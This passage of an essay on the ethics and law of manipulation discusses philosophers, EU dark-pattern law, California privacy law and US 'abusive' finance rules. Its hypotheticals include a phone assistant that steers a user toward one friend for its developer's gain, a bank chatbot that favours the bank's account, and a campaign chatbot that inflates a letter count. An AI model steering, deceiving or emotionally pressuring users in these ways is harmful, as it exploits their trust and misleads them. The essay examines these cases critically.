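Kant, whose ideas Ripstein develops, held in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that merely telling people something untrue does not violate their innate right to freedom, because it is up to them whether to believe it. He condemned lying on other grounds.

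A closer comparison is a stranger who gets into your home by pretending he has come to read the gas meter. You let him in, but your permission doesn't count because he got it by a trick. The comparison works well for deception, such as falsely claiming that kettles are running out, but less well for flattery, because people who know that a salesman is flattering them know roughly whom they are dealing with.

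Comparing manipulation to trespass can also make trivial acts seem serious. Theories that treat property rights as extremely strict face what Sobel calls the "Problem of Trivial Infringements", since they could make even kicking up dust that lands on someone a grave wrong. A similarly strict right against manipulation would forbid a host from calming a nervous guest by exaggerating how good he looks. The sensible reply is that wrongs vary in seriousness. The stranger in your bed has committed a fairly serious wrong, while the host has committed a tiny one or none at all.

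Fear may also explain part of our reaction to the nap. Someone who can enter your home unnoticed could do worse next time, so you would probably change the locks. Ripstein's example involves only one harmless visit, but it is hard to judge it without thinking about what the intruder might do later.

### Does manipulation take away a choice?

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation as such violates autonomy. In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), she gives two main reasons, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, manipulators usually need their victims to make a choice, so they do not take away the ability to choose. Second, an autonomous person would not necessarily reject all manipulation. Falling in love often involves manipulation, and many people would not want to do without it.

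In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss about deception. They suggest that when seduction is wrong because it deceives, the deception may be wrong because it violates autonomy. Another possible reply, to Buss's first point, is that people need more than the ability to choose. A traveller with a false map can still choose a road, but she has less control over where she ends up.

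Her second point is stronger, but it doesn't help most businesses. People who flirt usually expect some manipulation, much as football players expect their opponents to disguise a pass. A customer who asks a shopping assistant for advice has not agreed to be manipulated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty for explanations based on autonomy. A woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy and may have acted rightly on balance. Yet an honest way of helping her would have been better, so the manipulation still seems wrong in some way. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that the friend briefly undermined her autonomy but strengthened it overall.

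Manipulation could be wrong for a reason other than its effect on autonomy. Patricia Greenspan argues that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. This explains many cases of low-stakes steering. For example, if a company presents an assistant as helping the customer but designs it to favour the company's own products, it has broken the terms on which she asked for help. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, such as a right to one's property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gibert would have to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, which would be hard when the person loses nothing.

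### A person who does not care which option she gets

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her phone which of two friends to invite out for the evening, Ines or Marta. She is equally fond of them and would enjoy an evening with either just as much. The assistant's developer wants more people to use its messaging service, which Ines uses and Marta does not. The assistant says that Ines is just back from Lisbon and must have stories to tell, but does not mention that Marta is just back from Oslo. The woman invites Ines and has a lovely evening.

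This case is harder than that of the capricious buyer whom the US Supreme Court protected in Algoma, because the woman with the free evening has no preference. A capricious buyer does want one thing more than another, even if she can't justify it.

Perhaps the assistant did not override her will and so did her no wrong, since she wanted an evening with a friend and got one. Raz gives this answer some support in *The Morality of Freedom*. He imagines a man trapped in a pit who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, and concludes that the man is not autonomous. If control over trivial choices does not make someone autonomous, losing control of one such choice should not take much autonomy away.

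However, the woman may care who decides which friend she sees, and why, even if she doesn't care which one it is. She might be happy to toss a coin but object to a company steering her to Ines in order to promote its messaging service. In the same way, you can object to the stranger's nap even if you had no plans to use the bed that day. If she doesn't mind the company's role either, she probably has no complaint, but the company can't infer that from her being equally fond of Ines and Marta.

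**The wrong is in the method.** On this view, it doesn't matter that both evenings would have been equally good. Susser and colleagues could object that the developer hid its influence, and Klenk could object that the developer didn't care whether the assistant gave her a real reason to choose Ines.

But the woman's options are tied, so it is unclear what the method could have corrupted. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and the woman had no reason to prefer either friend. If all ways of breaking a tie are equally good, the assistant's way seems no worse than tossing a coin.

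This objection works well for an assistant that simply picks a name, but less well here, because the assistant gave a misleading reason. It made Ines seem more interesting company by mentioning only her trip. It also left out a fact the woman could have used, since even a mild dislike of being steered for profit could decide between two otherwise equal options.

Steering can wrong a person who loses nothing, but only slightly, about as much as a friend's white lie does. Susser and colleagues accept that people may tolerate more outside influence as consumers than as voters.

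**Repeated steering moves control to someone else.** Suppose the woman asks the same question twice a week for two years. Because of the steering, she sees Ines on 190 of those 208 evenings and Marta on 18, and Marta eventually stops calling. The woman did not mind whom she saw on any particular evening, but she wanted to keep both friends. The company has gained control over something she cares about, even though none of the individual choices it influenced mattered to her.

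Next Big Idea Club's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of Cass Sunstein's work, calls needless forms, hold times and other obstacles "manipulation by a thousand cuts". People usually notice these obstacles, but they are less likely to notice hundreds of small recommendations that all favour the same friend.

A critic can reply that if the woman minds losing Marta, the pattern has harmed her, so she is not an example of someone who loses nothing. If she does not mind, the critic can ask how 208 choices that each took nothing from her could add up to a wrong.

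Steering could wrong a person who loses nothing if being under someone else's control is bad in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A company that can settle hundreds of someone's small decisions without her noticing has a much weaker version of that power, even if it does her no harm.

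This reply applies best when one company has a great deal of influence over one person. If forty apps each influence a few of her choices in different directions, no company controls much of her life. The reply also gives little reason to object to one harmless recommendation on its own, but it does explain why someone might reasonably object to a system that makes thousands of them, for much the same reason you would change the locks after the nap.

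### Unavoidable defaults and willing delegation

An alphabetical list could also have ended the woman's friendship with Marta, since Ines would always come first. Designers have to put something first, and surgeons have to describe a risk in some way. Patients may be more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Since some influence is unavoidable, some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing it deliberately is not manipulative.

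The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway carriage so packed that everyone bumps into everyone else. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him.

The example is convincing, but partly because of the missed interview. If Jones had deliberately bumped a stranger into an equally comfortable spot so that he could read a poster, most people would find him rude at worst. The reply therefore shows that the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every deliberate influence, but it does not show that harmless steering is a serious wrong. Designers can often avoid the problem with little effort by putting equal options in random order or telling people what determines the order.

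Willing delegation is a better defence. A person can tell an assistant to choose for her without becoming less autonomous, just as she can lend her bed to a stranger. Susser and colleagues expect people to be able to give reasons they accept for what they do, but not to reflect on all of it. Someone who doesn't mind where she eats and wants to save time has a good reason to let someone else pick the restaurant.

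But people who delegate a choice make assumptions about whose interests it will serve. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, which most people understand as an attempt by health officials to discourage smoking. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures were the same. Likewise, the woman asked the assistant to choose on her behalf, not its developer's. If the developer had told her that the assistant favours users of its messaging service and she had accepted this, she would have little to complain about.

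The developer might reply that she would have agreed if asked. If that is true, the wrong is smaller, but the developer should still have asked her, just as the stranger should have asked to use your bed even if you would gladly have lent it.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein argues for a right against manipulation in three chapters of a 2025 book. In *Defining Manipulation*, he suggests defining manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, he gives two reasons why it is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare reason is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with those of outsiders who know less. In an earlier article, *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), he argued that people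 who accept either kind of reason should be prepared to endorse a moral right not to be manipulated.

The welfare reason hardly applies to the woman's choice on a single evening. She has no special knowledge about which friend would be better company, because neither would be. The welfare reason applies better to the two-year pattern, since she knows that she wants to keep both friendships and the developer may not know this. A right that covered the single evening would have to be justified mainly by the Kantian reason.

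Sunstein is more cautious about the law. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, he warns that a legal right could be too vague and broad, and suggests first banning the most egregious practices. He compares some manipulation to theft. The comparison fits a hidden fee well, but the woman lost nothing in her evening with Ines that a thief could have taken. Under this approach, she would probably have a moral complaint but no legal one, at least at first.

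Noggle doubted that blame or punishment was a good response to manipulation in general. To tell whether a stranger has acted manipulatively, we have to know what the stranger thought the other person ought to believe, want or feel, which is very hard to find out. Noggle therefore preferred to encourage people to examine their own intentions.

Susser and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by judging practices instead of individual encounters. They would ask whether someone tried to conceal an influence, meant it to exploit a weakness and aimed it at particular people. Software can make these questions easier to answer. The instructions given to the assistant might show that the developer wanted to favour users of its messaging service, and a test with the friends' names swapped could show whether the assistant favoured them.

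## Autonomy-based rules compared with consumer-protection law

If steering people's decisions can wrong them even when they lose nothing, lawmakers could respond with an autonomy-based rule, which would prohibit businesses from interfering with someone's decision whether or not any loss follows. Interference is hard to define, however, since a duty to "respect autonomy" doesn't help a designer decide how large to make a button.

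### Six kinds of interference

Brenncke starts from the information that EU law requires businesses to give consumers, such as the total price. Legislators require it because they assume that people can notice, understand and act on it. In a model decision, a consumer understands this information correctly, bases her choice on it and knows her own reasons.

Hardly anyone makes a model decision when buying a phone charger, and Brenncke does not think they have to. The law protects people's ability to make one, and they may choose not to use it. Suppose a man books a hotel because his sister liked it, and never opens the page about fees. He has chosen what to read, so nobody has interfered with him. If the hotel hides that page where he is unlikely to find it, the hotel has interfered, although he knows equally little about the fees in both cases.

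Ordinary advertising remains lawful on this account, even when it appeals to emotion or habit. Brenncke distinguishes it from interference using six categories derived from the designs that EU legislation already restricts.

| Category | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining required information | Makes people ignore or misunderstand it | Burying a fee between blocks of eye-catching text |
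| Deception | Creates false beliefs on which people base a decision | A double negative makes people think they have refused to share their data |
| Agreement without reflection | Leads people into a contract without thinking about its content | A green button that normally opens a game's next level suddenly buys something |
| Negative friction | Deters people from a decision through unreasonable time, effort or emotional cost | One click accepts all cookies, but refusing them takes fifty |
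| Non-neutral presentation | Steers people towards one option when asking them to choose | "Agree to all" is far more prominent than "Reject all" |
| Manipulation | Intentionally and covertly exploits people in one of the ways above | A company secretly picks the button design that best stops people noticing "Reject all" |

The last example is only an illustration, because Brenncke defines manipulation through the other five categories. Those five categories do not require intent, which matters for software that learns its own techniques. An AI companion that learned to plead with users at bedtime might not count as manipulative, but its pleading could still be negative friction if the emotional strain kept people from leaving.

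One design can fall into several categories. Suppose a hotel advertises a room at $100 a night and adds a compulsory $30 fee on the last page. A guest who never notices the fee has misunderstood required information. A guest who notices it has still gone through the booking process with a false belief about the price, and may feel she has spent too much time to start again. Brenncke would find interference even if she would happily have paid $130 from the start.

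Under an autonomy-based rule, an authority would still have to prove an effect in many cases. Brenncke objects to a service that takes one click to join and two to leave only if the extra click effectively deters people from leaving. Likewise, Brenncke objects to a prominent button only if it effectively steers people. Proving these effects would take evidence similar to what the Court of Justice required in Compass Banca, so an autonomy-based rule mainly relieves an authority of proving loss.

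Brenncke would ban only some interferences with people's decisions. To apply the DSA's word "materially", an authority would weigh how badly the design interfered with those decisions, how much the platform gained and what other harm consumers suffered. Lost money would strengthen the case for a ban, but no minimum loss would be required. The European Commission took a narrower approach in its decision against X, looking only at the design's role in the service.

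### Sorting 59 dark patterns

Categories like these are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, where they sort 59 known dark patterns into the three types of violation in Article 25 of the DSA. The patterns come from a catalogue that other researchers built by combining 262 definitions from academic and regulatory lists.

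Three of the study's four authors also helped to write Santos, Bielova and colleagues (2025), *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, which sets out how to tell the types apart:

- Deception creates a false belief, as a fake countdown clock does.
- Manipulation steers people without creating a false belief or constraining them, as a more prominent button can.
- Distortion or impairment constrains or pressures people into acting unwillingly. Someone who gives in to repeated requests knows exactly why.

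According to a summary of *Dark patterns and the EU digital services act*, two researchers classified each pattern separately and then settled their differences over three rounds. They placed 17 patterns under one type of violation and 42 under more than one, including 11 under all three types. Deception and manipulation overlapped most often.

Autoplay can belong to two types of dark pattern. Gunawan (2026) explains in *Dark Patterns and the AI Era* that it steers people towards watching more because the next video starts without their choosing it. It also constrains them if they cannot turn it off, or can do so only with unreasonable effort.

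The overlap causes few problems when an authority decides whether a platform broke the law, because any one of the three types is enough. But it could matter if courts decide that "materially" limits only the third type. A platform would then have a reason to argue that its design impaired people's choices without deceiving or manipulating them, and that the impairment was too slight to count.

Ahuja and colleagues also identified eight design factors that help explain why a pattern interferes with a decision. Four concern information: whether it is available and correct, and how the designer frames and presents it. The other four concern choices: whether they are available, how much effort they take, how far the design simplifies them and how it presents them.

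These factors may help designers more than the legal labels do, because they show what needs changing. For example, adding an easy off switch to autoplay addresses the missing choice and the effort, but the next video still starts by default.

When the researchers applied the factors to 34 of the more specific patterns, their agreement score was 0.679, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, they agreed on about 84% of judgements, which is fairly good for such abstract concepts.

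However, the score measures agreement between researchers who were developing the framework, and it covers only the factors, not the three types of violation. The researchers also judged written definitions of dark patterns, whereas an authority has the harder job of first deciding whether a real website matches the definition. A review of their paper, *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, notes that they call for testing with users, regulators and companies. They also applied the framework to X's blue badge and, like the Commission, found support for deception, but the badge was a comparatively easy case.

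Autonomy-based accounts can disagree with each other even when the members of one team agree. Suppose an online marketplace enlarges its "Agree" button to get more people to share their data, but nobody behaves differently. Santos and colleagues would count this as a potential violation "on purpose", which does not require an observable effect. Brenncke would treat the button as neutral because it did not effectively steer anyone. A legislature writing the rule would need to choose between these answers.

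### California's privacy law and "abusive" finance

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Brenncke calls the law the first to address dark patterns explicitly, and notes that Colorado, Connecticut and Texas have passed privacy laws that address similar concerns. The DETOUR Act, a federal bill before Congress in 2019 and again in 2023, would have restricted such interfaces on large online services.

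The California definition is broad, but the privacy law uses it mainly to decide what counts as consent. If a business obtains someone's agreement through a dark pattern, that agreement is not consent, and nobody has to show that the person lost money or that the business intended to mislead her. The rule therefore protects choices about personal data and does not ban dark patterns in every setting.

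The state's privacy regulator has enforced these requirements through detailed regulations that forbid making the more private option slower or harder to choose. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500 for several breaches. One was its use of a cookie tool that let people accept advertising cookies in one step but required two steps to refuse them.

Brenncke's test would have required evidence that the second step effectively deterred people. California's approach is simpler because a designer can count the steps before launching a website, and a regulator can count them afterwards. However, a company can break the rule by adding a click that changes nobody's decision. That seems an acceptable drawback of a clear rule about privacy settings, where making the two options equal usually costs very little.

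In consumer finance, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. A practice can be abusive if it materially interferes with someone's ability to understand a financial product's terms. It can also be abusive if a company takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's:

- lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- inability to protect her own interests; or
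- reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests.

The test concerns the company's conduct and advantage, and does not separately require substantial injury. Suppose a bank's chatbot offers to find a customer the savings account that suits her best. Two accounts are equally good for her, and the chatbot always recommends the one that earns the bank more. She loses nothing, but the bank has profited from her belief that the chatbot was working for her. An authority could argue that this advantage was unreasonable, though a court might disagree because the accounts were equally good for her.

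Actual cases have usually involved losses. In August 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal enforcer, ordered TD Bank to pay $122 million over its overdraft service. TD had given some new customers forms with the "enrolled" box already ticked, and the CFPB found that the bank had materially interfered with customers' ability to understand the service. The pre-ticked box fits Brenncke's category of agreement without reflection, but customers had also paid overdraft fees, so the case does not show how the standard would work without a loss.

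In a 2023 policy statement, the CFPB explained that it could show that a practice was abusive without proving substantial injury. It withdrew the statement in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and cut back its enforcement that year. The withdrawal did not change the statute, which state attorneys general can also enforce. New York has gone further by banning abusive practices in business generally. Its law, which took effect in February 2026, uses a similar definition and leaves enforcement of that ban to the state's attorney general.

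### A campaign with nothing to sell

The two approaches overlap. Brenncke sees EU consumer law as already partly autonomy-based. King (2025), in *Protecting User Autonomy in the Digital Age*, treats the DSA as part of the EU's consumer-protection framework. Consumer law differs most clearly from a general ban on using software to interfere with any decision, because it covers only dealings between businesses and their customers.

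Suppose a residents' group opposes a new bypass and offers a free chatbot that helps people write to the council. The chatbot tells everyone that 4,000 neighbours have already written, although only 60 have. A woman who had not planned to write sends a letter. The group sells nothing, and she loses five minutes.

| Point of comparison | Consumer-protection law | General autonomy-based rule |
|---|---|---|
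| Conduct reached | Mostly commercial dealings | Any decision, including whether to write to a council |
| What an authority must prove | A listed technique, a likely effect on a consumer's decision or, for US unfairness, injury | Interference with a decision, but no loss |
| Predictability for designers | Better, because courts and authorities have applied the rules for years | Poor unless regulators add detailed requirements |
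| Danger of banning harmless influence | Lower, because the rules mainly cover commerce | Higher, especially in politics and private life |
| Enforcement and remedies | Authorities and courts, with fines, orders and sometimes compensation | Whatever the statute provides; a new chance to choose is often the best remedy |

The autonomy-based rule has the better case on scope. It would cover the residents' group, which consumer law normally would not, and interference with choices that are hard to price. For example, *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* (Lechevalier, 2024) includes designs that make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

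A defender of consumer law can answer that it should be the main protection, with other laws filling particular gaps. Esposito and Ferreira take this view of addictive design, and see the DSA and the AI Act as useful but merely complementary to the UCPD. This approach works well for a commercial video platform but largely fails to cover the bypass campaign.

An autonomy-based rule makes cases easier for an authority to prove because the authority doesn't have to show loss. In the bypass campaign, it could compare the number of letters the chatbot claimed with the number actually sent. If it also had to show that the claim had an effect, it could compare how many people write after seeing the false number with how many write after seeing the true one.

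However, consumer law can be just as easy to enforce, because the UCPD does not require loss either. Violations of the autonomy-based rule are clearly easier to prove only in comparison with violations of laws that require injury, such as the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices.

Predictability for designers is one of the best arguments for consumer law, since a shop can look up earlier decisions about false discounts and hidden fees. But consumer law has not solved the problem of defining manipulation. Ruohonen and colleagues count at least seven EU laws that address dark patterns and object that none defines the term.

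Supporters of an autonomy-based rule can use Brenncke's categories as a middle layer between a vague general ban and a list that companies can evade with new designs. Industry has some reason to welcome this, since even the trade association BVDW accepts that manipulative design undermines trust in digital services. But the categories contain vague words such as "unreasonable", and California's experience suggests that regulators should turn them into specific requirements wherever they can.

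Autonomy-based rules could ban harmless influence. Suppose the residents' group corrects the number, and its chatbot instead describes lorries on the new road driving past the school that the woman's daughter attends. The description is accurate but frightens her into writing. A council that wanted the bypass might call this manipulation and try to have the chatbot shut down.

This is the most serious objection to a general autonomy-based rule. Ordinary campaigning often appeals to fear, anger or loyalty, and officials should not decide how much emotion an argument may contain. A legislature could reduce the danger by limiting the general rule to deception and obstruction, and banning manipulation only in commerce. This narrower rule would prohibit the false number but permit the description of the lorries, although even a ban on false political claims could raise free-speech problems. It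 would also permit a general chatbot to describe a wood so warmly that a man chose it over the lake, provided that everything it told him was true.

**Enforcement and remedies.** Consumer law often lets people recover something, such as a refund, which can encourage them to complain. An autonomy-based rule cannot rely on refunds when nobody has paid. The American examples also depend heavily on public authorities, because individuals cannot sue under California's privacy law over a dark pattern alone, and Dodd-Frank does not give them a claim for abusive practices. Enforcement may therefore stop if those authorities lose interest.

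But money is not always the right remedy, because a refund could not undo a decision the woman made because of a lie. California's rule deals directly with the interference by canceling consent that a business obtains through a dark pattern. The residents' group could similarly have to tell everyone the true number and help people withdraw their letters.

### Counting harm without making it a threshold

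Lawmakers can make interference unlawful and still take harm into account. EU consumer law already lets harm affect the fine, and since May 2022 it has given consumers harmed by an unfair practice a right to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or the end of the contract. If a false stock notice led a customer to buy a kettle that was the cheapest in town, the customer might have little to claim, but the retailer could still have to remove the notice.

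California's law on AI companions has a similar division, since individuals can sue only if a breach has injured them. The state's privacy law instead bases the penalty on intent, and the maximum fine is about three times as high for an intentional breach. Basing fines on intent may suit interference with choice better than basing them on loss, because a company that misleads users with a button deliberately has behaved worse than one that does so by accident, even if nobody loses money in either case.

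Brenncke would consider harm earlier, as one factor in deciding whether an interference is serious enough to ban. Di Porto's *The collective welfare dimension of dark patterns regulation* (2024) considers harm to society as a whole, which could guide authorities in choosing cases.

Whether a practice is lawful can depend on the stage at which harm counts. Suppose a marketplace asks two million people every day to turn on notifications, and each loses a few seconds. If harm is part of the test for a breach, the marketplace can argue that the practice is lawful. If harm affects only which cases an authority pursues, the practice is unlawful, though the authority may never act on it. The marketplace's designers would still have a reason to stop asking, since many companies try to obey rules that nobody is currently enforcing against them.

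Weighing harm in every case gives authorities flexibility but makes it harder for designers to know in advance what is allowed. Considering harm only when setting the penalty makes the rule clearer but turns many trivial mistakes into breaches. The second approach works well for precise requirements, such as offering "accept" and "reject" in the same number of steps, because companies can easily comply with them. There is more reason to weigh harm before finding a breach when the rule is an open-ended ban on manipulation.
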